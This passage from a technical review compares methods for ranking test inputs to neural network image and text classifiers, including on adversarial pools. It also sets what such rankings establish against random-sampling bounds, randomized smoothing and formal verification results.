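- A mutant that keeps its answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12.

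With error limits of 5%, the method selects the image when the ratio falls to 1/19 and discards it when the ratio reaches 19. Three changed answers in a row are enough to select an image, since they bring the ratio down to 1/27. Discarding an image takes 27 unchanged answers in a row. The images selected earliest rank first.

An image with a change rate near 10% can stay between the limits for hundreds of mutants. To prevent this, Rahman and Eisty first run the test on a small sample of the pool and note how many mutants it takes to settle 90% of the images. They use that number as the maximum for the rest and discard any image still undecided at that point. The method is therefore partly a selection method, and it may discard failures.

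The ranking assumes that the imitation's class boundaries are similar to those of the model under test, and that the images sensitive to mutation are the ones the model misclassifies. High agreement on the validation set supports the first assumption for ordinary images, but the two networks may still differ on adversarial ones. Rahman and Eisty acknowledge that an inaccurate imitation could give even ordinary images high scores.

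The ranking does not need access to the model's weights, but the attacks used in the experiments did. Rahman and Eisty made their adversarial images by running two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), on the models under test. They describe these attacks as needing mainly a model's predictions, but the standard forms of both use the model's gradients, which a tester cannot calculate from predicted classes alone. For a closed model, the tester would have to use an attack that needs only the outputs, or attack the imitation and hope that the altered images also fool the closed model.

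### What each method needs

The table compares the access each method requires. Li and colleagues measured the times by ranking the 10,000 ordinary test images of CIFAR-10 with the network ResNet-20. They did not test Rahman and Eisty's method.

| Method | What the tester needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | output probabilities | 0.03 seconds |
| Neuron activation coverage, additional method | hidden outputs | 7.9 seconds |
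| k-multisection coverage, additional method | hidden outputs, training data | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| Distance-based surprise | hidden outputs, training data | 17 minutes 39 seconds |
| PRIMA | weights | 48 minutes 23 seconds |
| DuFP | features, labelled training data | 10.8 seconds |
| Rahman and Eisty | predicted classes, starting images | – |

Only DeepGini and the imitation method work on a closed model, and DeepGini works only if the interface returns probabilities. Owners of a model can usually meet the other methods' requirements. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* describes TDPR, which ranks an input by how the network's response to it developed during training, so even an owner cannot use it without records from the training run.

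### Labelling costs and inherited labels

For ordinary images, prioritization mainly saves human work. Byun and colleagues note that test inputs are often easy to collect but costly to label, and that if a program could label them reliably, nobody would need the network. Some labels also require experts, as in medical diagnosis, an example from Li and colleagues, who add that several people usually check each label.

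If a person needs ten seconds to label an image, labelling 10,000 images takes almost 28 hours, while labelling the first 500 takes 83 minutes. DeepGini must still run the network on all 10,000 images, but this takes seconds on a small network. If most of the failures are among the first 500 images, the tester can stop there and save more than a day of work.

An adversarial image made from a labelled photograph inherits the photograph's label, so nobody has to label it. A tester can check whether the network misclassifies the image by running the network once and comparing the predicted class with the label.

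DeepGini needs the output of that same run. By the time it can calculate a score, the tester can already see whether the network is wrong. Take two altered images of a 7:

- The network gives the first a probability of 0.55 for 7 and 0.45 for 1. The answer is correct, and the DeepGini score is 0.495.
- It gives the second 0.01 for 7 and 0.99 for 1. The answer is wrong, and the score is 0.02.

DeepGini ranks the correctly classified input ahead of the misclassified one, while comparing predictions with labels ranks the misclassified input first, with no extra model runs and less arithmetic. Across the whole pool, this comparison places every misclassified input ahead of every correctly classified one, so no score can improve on it. It can also replace coverage, surprise, PRIMA and DuFP, because these methods also run the model under test on every image and so already produce the predictions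 it needs.

Feng and colleagues are right that these runs take little effort compared with labelling when the images are unlabelled, but if the labels are already known, the ranking saves no labelling and only adds work.

Adversarial pools are still useful for research. Researchers can hide the known labels, rank the images as if they were unlabelled, and then use the labels to evaluate the ranking. This imitates a company that collects inputs from its users, some of whom are hostile. The company doesn't have the original images, so it can't copy their labels. A ranking can save it labelling work, just as it does for ordinary inputs.

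### Saving runs of the model

The imitation method could save runs, because it ranks an adversarial image without showing it to the model under test. Building the imitation takes runs too, though. If the tester uses q runs to build it and then tests the first k images of a pool of n, there is a saving only when

q + k < n

For example, building and validating an imitation of the model with 1,000 starting images, 1,000 validation images and three rounds of 2,000 new images takes 8,000 runs of the model. With a pool of 10,000 images, the tester then saves runs only by testing fewer than 2,000 of them. The tester can save more with a larger pool, or with several pools for the same model, because the imitation can be reused until the model changes.

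Saving runs of the model under test does not necessarily save computation. If a mutant takes a hundredth of the computation of that model, running 100 mutants on an image takes as much as running the model once. The sequential test reduces the number of mutants, but the method still makes most sense when the model is far larger than the imitation, or when its owner charges for each run or limits the number of attempts. *A Noise-Sensitivity-Analysis-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alipay's face authentication, which restricts repeated attacks.

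The computation that prioritization saves also depends on the attack that created the pool. A tester who ran 100 steps of PGD on the model for every image has already used at least 100 runs per image, so skipping the final check would save less than 1% of the total.

Zhang and colleagues avoid more of this work by ranking the original images before the attack. They run the model once on each image and rank the images by how concentrated the output probabilities are. For one of their scores, they sort an image's probabilities in descending order and add up the differences between neighbours, dividing the first by 1, the second by 2, and so on. A low total suggests that a small change to the image could alter the predicted class.

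In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one MNIST digit has top probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, for a total of 0.72. Another has 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, for a total of 0.93. The attack should start with the first digit because its total is lower. When the researchers made 50 randomly altered copies of each digit, the network misclassified eight copies of the first and five of the second.

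Ranking 10,000 original images this way takes 10,000 runs, whereas a 100-step attack on all of them takes a million steps. A tester who needs only a few hundred adversarial examples can attack the highest-ranked originals first and stop once there are enough, but finding out how many of the 10,000 withstand the attack still requires attacking them all.

### Doubtful labels, diagnosis and retraining

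Inherited labels are reliable only if the alteration leaves the content of the image unchanged. Rahman and Eisty warn that adversarial images near a boundary between classes can be hard even for people to classify. A heavily altered 7 may look like a 1, and the network would then be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Someone has to inspect such images, and a ranking can set the order. DeepGini may be a poor choice because it favours images for which the network gives two classes similar probabilities, and people may find some of those ambiguous too.

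Engineers also have work to do after the failures are known. If the network misclassifies 4,000 images in a pool, they can study only some of them to find out why. Grouping the images by fault type may be more useful for choosing which to study than a score that separates failures from correct answers, which is little help when all 4,000 are failures. Rahman and Eisty define a fault type as a pair of correct and predicted classes, such as a 7 classified as a 1, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 types for ten digits. An engineer could look at one example of each type before returning to the most common ones.

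A ranking can also help with retraining. Feng and colleagues add the first 1% to 10% of the ranked tests to the training data and train the network again, which limits the number of labels they need when the images are unlabelled. The labels of adversarial images are already known, so a developer with enough computation could retrain on every failure in the pool. Weiss and Tonella point out that the most useful images for retraining are those that the training data represents poorly, whether or not the network currently misclassifies them. The best order for finding failures may therefore not be the best order for retraining.

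## How well the rankings find adversarial failures

The fourth premise in the argument for ranking is that it brings failures forward with little computation. Experiments on ordinary test images support this, since sorting by the network's output probabilities takes seconds and puts most failures near the front. On adversarial images, the results depend on the attack. In a 2026 comparison, the same sorting did no better than a random order on three of six adversarial pools. Rahman and Eisty's method for closed models also ordered its images no better than chance in their experiments.

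### APFD and the fault detection rate

APFD measures how early an ordering reveals the failures. For a pool of n tests with k failures, where oᵢ is the position of the i-th failure, it is

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₖ)/(k × n) + 1/(2n)

Suppose a pool has ten images and the four failures are at positions 1, 2, 4 and 7. The positions add up to 14, so APFD = 1 − 14/40 + 1/20 = 0.70.

No ordering of this pool can score 1. The best one has the failures at positions 1 to 4 and scores 0.80, and the worst has them at positions 7 to 10 and scores 0.20. The limits depend only on the share of tests that fail, p = k/n. In the best order the positions add up to k(k + 1)/2, which gives

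highest APFD = 1 − (k + 1)/(2n) + 1/(2n) = 1 − p/2

The worst order puts every failing input last and scores p/2. A random order averages 0.5 for any p. If 10% of a pool fails, APFD can range from 0.05 to 0.95, but if 80% fails, it can only range from 0.40 to 0.60. A score of 0.58 is therefore poor in the first pool but close to perfect in the second, so a raw APFD is hard to interpret without the maximum for that pool.

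Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling the score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1:

normalized APFD = (APFD − p/2)/(1 − p)

The example above then scores 0.83, and a random order still averages 0.5.

The fault detection rate applies to a tester who examines only a selection of the pool:

fault detection rate = failures in the selection / min(size of the selection, failures in the pool)

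The measure uses a minimum because three images cannot contain four failures. In the example, the first three images include two failures, for a score of 2/3, and the first five include three, for a score of 3/4. Li and colleagues call the same measure test-relative coverage.

A large selection gets a high rate even when the tester chooses it at random. A random share s of the pool contains about the same share of the failures, so its rate is about the larger of s and p, where p is the share of images that fail. For example, a random nine-tenths of a pool scores about 0.9 when fewer than nine-tenths of the images fail. Readers therefore need to know the size of the selection as well as its rate.

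### DeepGini's first results and their replication

DeepGini ranks images by how evenly the network's output probabilities are spread, with the most even first. Feng and colleagues compared it with rankings based on neuron coverage and on surprise. The table gives some of their results for LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST. The mixed pool contained the 10,000 ordinary test images and 39,705 adversarial ones.

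| Ranking method | Normalized APFD, ordinary pool | Time | Normalized APFD, mixed pool | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.984 | 0.45 seconds | 0.991 | 2 seconds |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.658 | 20 minutes | 0.490 | 79 minutes |
| Neuron activation coverage | 0.384 | 4 seconds | 0.307 | 16 seconds |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 0.023 | 11 seconds | 0.001 | 59 seconds |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 0.599 | 9.5 hours | – | over 12 hours |

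The network misclassified all the adversarial images, so about 80% of the mixed pool failed. Raw APFD therefore could not exceed about 0.60 on that pool, and DeepGini's normalized score of 0.991 corresponds to a raw score just below that limit.

The score of 0.001 for top-1 coverage is suspicious. The first 96 tests reached the maximum coverage, so coverage could not rank the other 49,609. Ordering those tests at random would have given a score of about 0.5. A score near 0 means that nearly all the failures came last, so something other than chance must have ordered the tied tests. This baseline therefore shows little about how DeepGini compares with a fair alternative.

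Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison in 2022 with their own code, 39 ranking methods and 32,200 trained models. They replaced the adversarial images with images corrupted by noise, blur or similar defects, because they expected adversarial images to give DeepGini an unfair advantage. Their simplest baseline was 1 minus the highest output probability. Their text dataset, IMDB, consists of film reviews that a network classifies as positive or negative.

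| Pool | DeepGini | 1 minus highest probability | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| MNIST with corrupted images | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST with corrupted images | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 with corrupted images | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| IMDB | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| IMDB with corrupted text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

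Both scores based on output probabilities took one to three seconds, nearly all of it spent running the network. Distance-based surprise took 17 to 19 minutes on the image pools. Most coverage methods scored close to 0.5, and some well below it.

The simple baseline matched DeepGini to two decimal places on every pool, and Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant difference between them. DeepGini therefore outperforms coverage and surprise because it uses the output probabilities, and its particular formula adds no measurable benefit.

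Scores on CIFAR-10 are lower partly because the maximum possible score is lower. The networks misclassified about 31% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so if these are raw scores, none could exceed about 0.85. A score of 0.71 is still well above what a random order would get. For ordinary and corrupted inputs, therefore, ranking brings failures forward with almost no computation.

### DeepGini on a mixture of attacks

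Li and colleagues tested adversarial pools in 2026. They attacked each test image with FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW or DeepFool, chosen at random. Each pool combined half of the ordinary images with half of the attacked ones. For the two text datasets, AGNews and DBPedia, they used two attacks designed for text.

The table gives raw APFD for DeepGini and for DuFP, the paper's own method, which compares an input's features with those of the training data. The paper does not report what share of each adversarial pool failed, so the last column is an estimate based on each network's accuracy and the assumption that every attack succeeded. If some attacks failed, the true ceiling was higher.

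| Dataset | DeepGini, ordinary | DeepGini, adversarial | DuFP, adversarial | Ceiling if every attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| AGNews | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DBPedia | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

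On the first three datasets, DeepGini's score drops from good to about that of a random order. The limit on the highest possible score does not explain the drop, since a perfect ranking would have scored at least 0.70.

DeepGini scored much higher on ImageNet-100 and the text datasets, but those pools were easier. The scores exceed the estimated ceiling, which is possible only if many attacks failed. On ImageNet-100, DuFP could not have reached 0.85 if the network had misclassified more than 30% of the pool. Half the pool was attacked images, so the network must have classified at least about half of those correctly. The ImageNet-100 results therefore do not show that DeepGini would work well on a pool full of successful attacks on that network.

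DuFP recovers much of the loss on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. If every attack succeeded, its normalized scores are about 0.86 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.83 on SVHN, but only 0.64 on CIFAR-10. If some attacks failed, the scores are lower.

Plain neuron activation coverage scored higher than DuFP on the adversarial SVHN pool (0.69 against 0.66), and it scored 0.63 on adversarial Fashion-MNIST. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes may activate rarely used neurons. But on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images the ranking scored 0.32, far worse than chance, so a tester who doesn't know whether a pool contains adversarial inputs could not safely rely on it.

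### Why confident errors come last

DeepGini ranks a misclassified input late when the network gives the wrong class a high probability. Some attacks, such as BIM and PGD, produce many such inputs. They take repeated steps that increase the network's loss and usually continue after the predicted class has changed, so the wrong class can reach a probability near 1.

CW and DeepFool instead search for a change just large enough to alter the predicted class, so the network often remains uncertain. Weiss and Tonella were thinking of such minimal changes when they predicted that adversarial images would give DeepGini an advantage.

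A simplified pool shows how a mixture of attacks can produce a score of 0.5. It has 50 ordinary images, all classified correctly, and 50 adversarial images, all misclassified. DeepGini might order them as follows:

- Positions 1 to 20 hold 20 adversarial images from CW and DeepFool, on which the network is uncertain.
- Positions 21 to 80 hold the 50 ordinary images, with 10 adversarial images from FGSM spread evenly among them.
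- Positions 81 to 100 hold 20 adversarial images from BIM and PGD, on which the network is confidently wrong.

The failures have an average position of 50.5, so APFD is exactly 0.5, while the maximum is 0.75. But a tester with time for only 20 images would find 20 failures, compared with about ten in a random order. A tester who wanted to find every failure would have to examine the whole pool, because the confident errors come last.

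Correcting the probabilities does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues also tested FAST and NNS, two methods that aim to make a network's confidence more reliable before ranking. On the three weak datasets, FAST scored 0.49 to 0.52, and NNS, which also uses the network's certainty about similar inputs, scored 0.53 to 0.58. CertPri, which ranks inputs by how difficult it is to move them in feature space, scored 0.49 to 0.52, even though its designers had robustness to attacks in mind.

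### Comparing saved copies of the network

*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, published in October 2026, also starts from the problem that networks can be confidently wrong. It presents NCIP, which runs each input through 30 copies of the network saved at different stages of training. It ranks an input high if the copies' predictions differ from the final network's, or if the final network gives its top two classes similar probabilities.

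The paper reports RAUC, which is roughly raw APFD divided by its ceiling. A perfect order scores 1, but a random order scores 1/(2 − p) instead of 0.5. The adversarial pools contained only attacked images, from FGSM, PGD, BIM and CW. Judging by the scores for random orders, between 66% and 91% of each pool failed. A score of 0.9 on such a pool is therefore less impressive than it looks. These are the averages over six image classifiers:

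| Ranking method | RAUC, first 500 images | RAUC, whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.795 | 0.834 |
| DeepGini | 0.964 | 0.895 |
| NCIP | 0.962 | 0.937 |
| TDPR | 0.966 | 0.946 |

TDPR, an earlier method that also uses records from training, did slightly better than NCIP. Neither had a meaningful advantage over DeepGini in the first 500 images, but both did better than it over the whole pool, where later failures also count. This fits the simplified example above, in which DeepGini ranks the uncertain failures first and the confident ones last.

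The differences are clearer in normalized APFD. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, DeepGini scores about 0.67, NCIP 0.85 and TDPR 0.88. On one of the two TinyImageNet classifiers, DeepGini is no better than a random order over the whole pool.

Copies of the network saved earlier in training may help because an attack adapts an image to the final weights. An earlier copy has different weights, so it may still classify the image correctly. Its disagreement with the final network then reveals an error that the final network made with high confidence. On ordinary images the benefit is usually small. NCIP scored 0.952 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, against 0.942 for DeepGini. The largest gain was on film reviews with a transformer, from 0.725 to 0.844.

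### Running times on larger pools

The rankings that do better on confident errors take more computation. Li and colleagues timed DeepGini at 0.06 seconds or less on every pool. DuFP took 35 seconds for the 26,032 SVHN images and 19 minutes for DBPedia, which has 70,000 test texts and 560,000 training texts. NCIP runs every input through 30 networks, about 30 times as many runs as DeepGini needs.

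Some older methods scale much worse. On SVHN, distance-based surprise took almost ten hours, and k-multisection coverage had not finished after 100 hours. PRIMA, which creates mutants of both the images and the network, took 71 minutes. It scored 0.59 on the adversarial pool, below DuFP.

The probability scores take little computer time to compute, and so does DuFP on most pools. But a k-multisection ranking that runs for more than 100 hours uses more computer time than many verification jobs, and it does not produce a proof.

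### Rahman and Eisty's results

Rahman and Eisty claim that their method finds more failures than the alternatives, and sooner. It ranks adversarial images using mutants of a small imitation network, so it needs only the predicted classes from the model under test. They tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with two attacks and three ways of creating mutants, which gives 24 comparisons. They tuned the attacks so that the networks misclassified between 25% and 42% of the adversarial images.

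Their APFD scores do not support the claim about speed. The scores are normalized so that a perfect order would get 1. Their method scored between 0.494 and 0.505 in all 24 comparisons, with an average of 0.4996. It had the highest score in 11 of them, but by margins too small to matter, such as 0.5015 to 0.5014 against the highest-probability score. An engineer who examined the selected images in this order would find failures no sooner than in a random order.

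The random baseline also has a problem. It scored about 0.40 in three comparisons, and a random ordering of thousands of images would almost never produce that score.

The method's fault detection rate averaged 0.91, compared with 0.89 for random selection, which did better in 8 of the 24 comparisons. In one comparison, random selection scored 1.058 and another method scored 1.003, which is impossible because the rate cannot exceed 1. Six entries in the table for the diversity of failures also exceed that measure's maximum of 1.

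Rahman and Eisty do not report how many images their method selected, but the high scores for random selection suggest that the selections were very large. Random selection scores whichever is larger, the share of the pool that fails or the share that the tester selects. At most 42% of any pool failed, so the valid random scores of 0.77 to 0.97 imply that the method selected about 77% to 97% of the images. The method would then save a tester between 3% and 23% of the runs, before counting the runs needed to build the imitation.

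In the first comparison, for example, random selection scored 0.87 and Rahman and Eisty's method scored 0.95. If both selected 87% of the pool, the method discarded 13% of the images but only 5% of the failures, a modest improvement on chance.

However, other entries contradict this inference. In the same comparison, 42% of the pool failed. A selection of 87% of the pool would therefore have contained at least 69% of the failures, even if every discarded image had been a failure, but one baseline, kernel density estimation, scored only 0.18. The scores cannot all come from the same pool and selection size, although Rahman and Eisty describe taking equally many images for every method. Without the selection sizes or corrected tables, their experiments give little reason to believe that the method ranks failures early.

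None of the other methods compared here can rank images for a model that returns only a predicted class.

### Retraining on the top-ranked images

Researchers also judge rankings by how much a network improves after retraining on the top-ranked images. Feng and colleagues ranked half of their adversarial images, retrained on the first 10% and measured accuracy on the other half. Retraining on the images ranked highest by DeepGini raised accuracy from 0 to an average of 0.96 over eight networks, compared with between 0.83 and 0.85 for the coverage methods. Feng and colleagues did not report results for retraining on randomly chosen images.

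Weiss and Tonella added a comparison with random selection and found much smaller benefits. Retraining on images selected with DeepGini gave between 0.07 and 1.3 percentage points more accuracy than retraining on the same number of random images. The largest gains came from pools with corrupted images.

In Rahman and Eisty's experiments, random selection did better than their method. Averaged over the 24 comparisons, retraining raised accuracy on adversarial images by 11.7 percentage points with random selection, 8.8 with their method and 3.7 with DeepGini. For VGG-16 on MNIST with FGSM, retraining on their method's choices lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points, while retraining on random choices raised it by 14 to 19. Their other tables contain errors, so these figures may be unreliable too. But the figures support the same conclusion as Weiss and Tonella's, that a gain after retraining is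 evidence for a ranking only if it exceeds the gain from the same number of random images.

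## What a proof, an estimate and a passed test each establish

Finding failures early does not serve the purpose of a proof for anyone who needs assurance about untried inputs, so the last premise in the argument for ranking fails for them. A ranking with no failures near the front gives no upper limit on how many failures lie further back. Random tests do give a limit, and several methods between testing and proof give stronger ones. A correct proof rules out exceptions in the region it covers, but verifiers contain bugs and have reported proofs of false properties.

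### What one failure and one proof cover

One failure proves that the network can make a mistake, whether the tester found it by ranking, by an attack or by luck, but it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

A proof is conclusive about its own region but is only evidence about other images. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved a CIFAR-10 network robust and correct on 66.04% of 10,000 test images at ε = 2/255. That result consists of 6,604 separate proofs, but it gives only an estimate of the share of new photographs for which α,β-CROWN could prove the same. If the new photographs come from the same source as the test images, the usual 95% confidence interval for that share is 65.1% to 67.0%. The interval doesn't apply to photographs from a different camera, though the 6,604 proofs still hold.

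### 3,000 clean tests

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random and the network classifies all of them correctly. If the network misclassified a share p of all inputs, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the network misclassifies fewer than about one input in 1,000. This assumes that the inputs were drawn independently and from the same source as those the network will receive in use.

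The first 3,000 inputs of a ranking don't support such a statement. For example, a pool of 100,000 images might contain 5,000 failures, in all of which the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99. DeepGini ranks every image the network is less certain about ahead of these failures. If the network classifies at least 3,000 of those less certain images correctly, the top 3,000 may contain no failures, although 5% of the pool fails. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 150 failures, and the chance of it containing none is about 1 in 10⁶⁷.

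When the first tests in a ranking all pass, a tester still has some reason to expect few failures further back if the same ranking method put nearly all the failures first in earlier, fully labelled pools. This inference depends on the new pool resembling the old ones, and can fail badly if it doesn't. For example, DeepGini scored well on ordinary images but dropped to chance level on some adversarial pools.

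Testers can combine a ranking with a valid estimate if they also draw some inputs from the lower ranks and weight the results. Suppose a pool has 10,000 images. The tester checks a random half of the top 1,000 and a random twentieth of the other 9,000, and finds 100 failures in the first group and 9 in the second. Each failure in the first group stands for two, and each in the second for 20:

100 × 2 + 9 × 20 = 380 failures, or 3.8% of the pool

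Without the weights, the estimated failure rate would be 11.5%, from 109 failures among 950 checked images. Weighting works only if every image had some chance of being selected. If a tester checks only the top of the list, the remaining images have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

### When one billionth of a region fails

If the network misclassifies one billionth of the volume of the ε-region around an image of a 7, a tester who tries 3,000 random points has about a 3 in a million chance of finding a failure. A 95% chance requires three billion points, which would take about three and a half days at 10,000 images per second.

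An attacker may find the same failures immediately. Each pixel's change counts as positive if it pushes the network towards the wrong class and negative if it pushes away. In a random image from the region, most of the 784 changes cancel out, and their sum is typically around 16ε in size. If the network makes a mistake whenever the sum exceeds 97ε, random images cause a mistake about once in a billion times. An attack that follows the gradient moves every pixel in the harmful direction and can reach 784ε, so it needs only about an eighth of the change it is allowed. Goodfellow and colleagues used this adding up of tiny changes to explain adversarial examples.

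If the failures instead form an isolated pocket with no gradient leading to it, an attack may miss them too. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to have such pockets, and strong attacks failed to find them. A sound verifier could not report a region containing such a pocket as robust, and a complete one would eventually return a counterexample, though perhaps not within its time limit. Ranking the test images could help only if the pool already contained one from the pocket.

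Whether failures in one billionth of the region matter depends on where the input changes come from. If they come from random sensor noise spread evenly over the region, an error rate of one in a billion may be acceptable, and an estimate of that rate is more useful to the user than a proof. If someone is searching for failures, the share of the region that failures occupy is nearly irrelevant.

### Randomized smoothing

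Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for every point in a region without analysing the network's layers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its standard form in 2019. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on all the copies and take the most frequent class. This vote defines a new, "smoothed" classifier.
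3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p for the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class.
4. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same class to every image within an L₂ distance R of the original:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.999 into about 3.1.

For example, let σ be 0.25 and suppose the network classifies all 10,000 noisy copies as a 7. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.9993, and R is 0.80. Ten times as many copies would raise R only to 0.95. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that the random noise gave a misleading count. Otherwise, the guarantee holds everywhere within the distance R.

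The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still misclassify images in a small pocket. Relying on the guarantee therefore means deploying the vote, which takes many runs per prediction, and the noise usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The guarantee also suits L₂ better than L∞. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by ε produces an L₂ distance of 28ε, so R = 0.80 covers an L∞ limit of about 0.029. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values, the same R covers a change of only about half a brightness level in each value.

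The method handles large networks. In 2019, Cohen and his co-authors certified an ImageNet classifier as correct on 49% of test images for L₂ changes of up to 0.5. The method needs only predicted classes, so it also works through an online interface if the user can run the classifier enough times.

### DeepPAC and conformal methods

DeepPAC, a tool published in 2022, allows for exceptions in a small share of the region. Its name refers to "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a result holds with high confidence for all but a small share of cases. DeepPAC runs the network on random points in the region and fits a linear function to the lead of one class over another. It also finds a margin large enough to cover the difference between the function and the actual lead at every point tried. It then calculates the function's minimum over the region, which is easy because the function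 is linear. If that minimum is above the margin, DeepPAC reports the network as robust in this weaker sense.

The number of points it needs depends on the permitted share of exceptions q, the risk η that the whole statement is wrong, and the number m of quantities to fit:

number of points ≥ (2/q) × (ln(1/η) + m)

With q = 1%, η = 0.1% and 786 quantities to fit (784 slopes, a constant and the margin), this comes to about 159,000 points. DeepPAC reduces the number by fitting the less important slopes on a first sample, which leaves fewer quantities to fit on the second. With 20 left, 5,400 points are enough. Lowering q to one billionth would raise this to 54 billion.

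Conformal methods need even weaker assumptions. Suppose a tester runs the network on 999 random points from the region and the correct class leads by at least 0.2 in all of them. If the tester draws one more point in the same way, the chance that its lead falls below 0.2 is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for any network, because each of the 1,000 points is equally likely to have the smallest lead. The bound assumes that the new point comes from the same random process as the others. An attacker's image does not, so neither DeepPAC nor a conformal method limits the chance that an attack succeeds.

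DeepPAC did not enter the 2025 or 2026 verification competition. NNV's statistical mode for larger networks and inputs is a conformal method, and NNV's successor n2v, which entered in 2026, also has one. The competition's totals count probabilistic "holds" results together with proofs. In 2026, NNV's 93 probabilistic "holds" results on the CIFAR-100 benchmark were in the same column as the results of tools that offer only proofs.

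### What CertPri certifies

Zheng and colleagues describe CertPri as a "certifiable" ranking method, which suggests that a ranking might come with a guarantee after all. The guarantee concerns a distance. CertPri takes the class that the network predicts, with probability p, and sets a higher target probability:

target = the smaller of p × (1 + ln(1 + p)) and 1

It then asks how far the image would have to move for the network to reach the target. If L is the steepest rate at which the gap between target and probability can change nearby, the image must move at least

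(target − p)/L

For p = 0.5, the target is 0.70. If L is 4, the image has to move at least 0.05. CertPri ranks images with the shortest minimum distance first, because Zheng and colleagues found on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that misclassified images tend to have to move less than correctly classified ones.

The bound limits how quickly the network can become more confident in its present answer, whether or not that answer matches the correct label. A short distance is only statistically linked to failure, as uncertainty is in DeepGini. A misclassified image with a long minimum distance therefore goes to the back of the ranking, even though its bound is correct.

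The bound is also an estimate. Nobody can measure the gradient at every nearby point, so CertPri measures it at 60 random points, in six batches of ten. It takes the largest value from each batch, fits a Weibull distribution with a finite upper end to those six numbers, and uses that upper end as L. Extreme value theory justifies this kind of curve for maxima of large samples, but six maxima of ten values each are very little data. If the true L were 10 instead of 4, the image in the example might need to move only 0.02, rather than the supposed minimum of 0.05.

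Zheng and colleagues also tested rankings against attackers who know how the ranking works. In these tests, CertPri scored 0.88 on RAUC, where a perfect order scores 1, and DeepGini scored 0.54. However, the attacks targeted other scores, based on surprise, confidence and sensitivity to mutation, and none tried to create misclassified images with a long minimum distance. Zheng and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot use movement cost as an objective, but someone who can compute the gradients could at least search for such images. CertPri's near-random results in the later comparison by Li and colleagues are another reason not to read "certifiable" as a guarantee about failures.

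### SobolBox and bounds from the wrong side

SobolBox has the opposite problem. It tests a property by sampling, but when it finds no violation, it reports the property as true, as a verifier would after proving it.

SobolBox and a verifier err in opposite directions. Suppose a network's output must not exceed 0.6, but its true maximum is 0.62. A verifier calculates an upper bound that can't be below 0.62, say 0.65, and returns "unknown" if it can neither tighten that bound nor find a counterexample. SobolBox calculates the largest output it has found, which can't be above 0.62. If that is 0.58, it wrongly reports that the property holds. More computation brings both numbers closer to 0.62, but stopping a verifier early can't make it report a false property as true.

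Kaulen and colleagues count both incorrect answers and answers without a valid counterexample as errors. SobolBox had 55 errors in 2025, compared with five for NeuralSAT and two for CORA. The penalties put SobolBox last, although it settled more queries than NNV (1,439 against 1,101).

In 2026 SobolBox searched more thoroughly and had only two such results, both on the cGAN benchmark, whose 21 queries concern an image generator with five inputs. It reported nine of the properties as true, while the two best verifiers each proved eight and left one query open. The ninth is probably that open query, in which case nobody knows whether SobolBox is right. The low error count shows that its search has become better at finding counterexamples, but a property it reports as "true" has still only passed a test.

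### Verdicts that depend on rounding

Real verifiers also produce errors, many of which involve rounding. Computers usually run networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, if a program starts with 100,000,000, adds 1 and then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts first, it gets 1. Different processors add a layer's terms in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same image, which can change the predicted class when two classes are almost tied.

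In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the property on the hardware where a tool found them, but not on the machine that checked them. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. One required an exact violation, and the other accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth.

| Tool | Properties reported as true | Incorrect or unsupported, exact check | Incorrect or unsupported, with tolerance |
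|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 926 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 747 | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 0 | 2 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |

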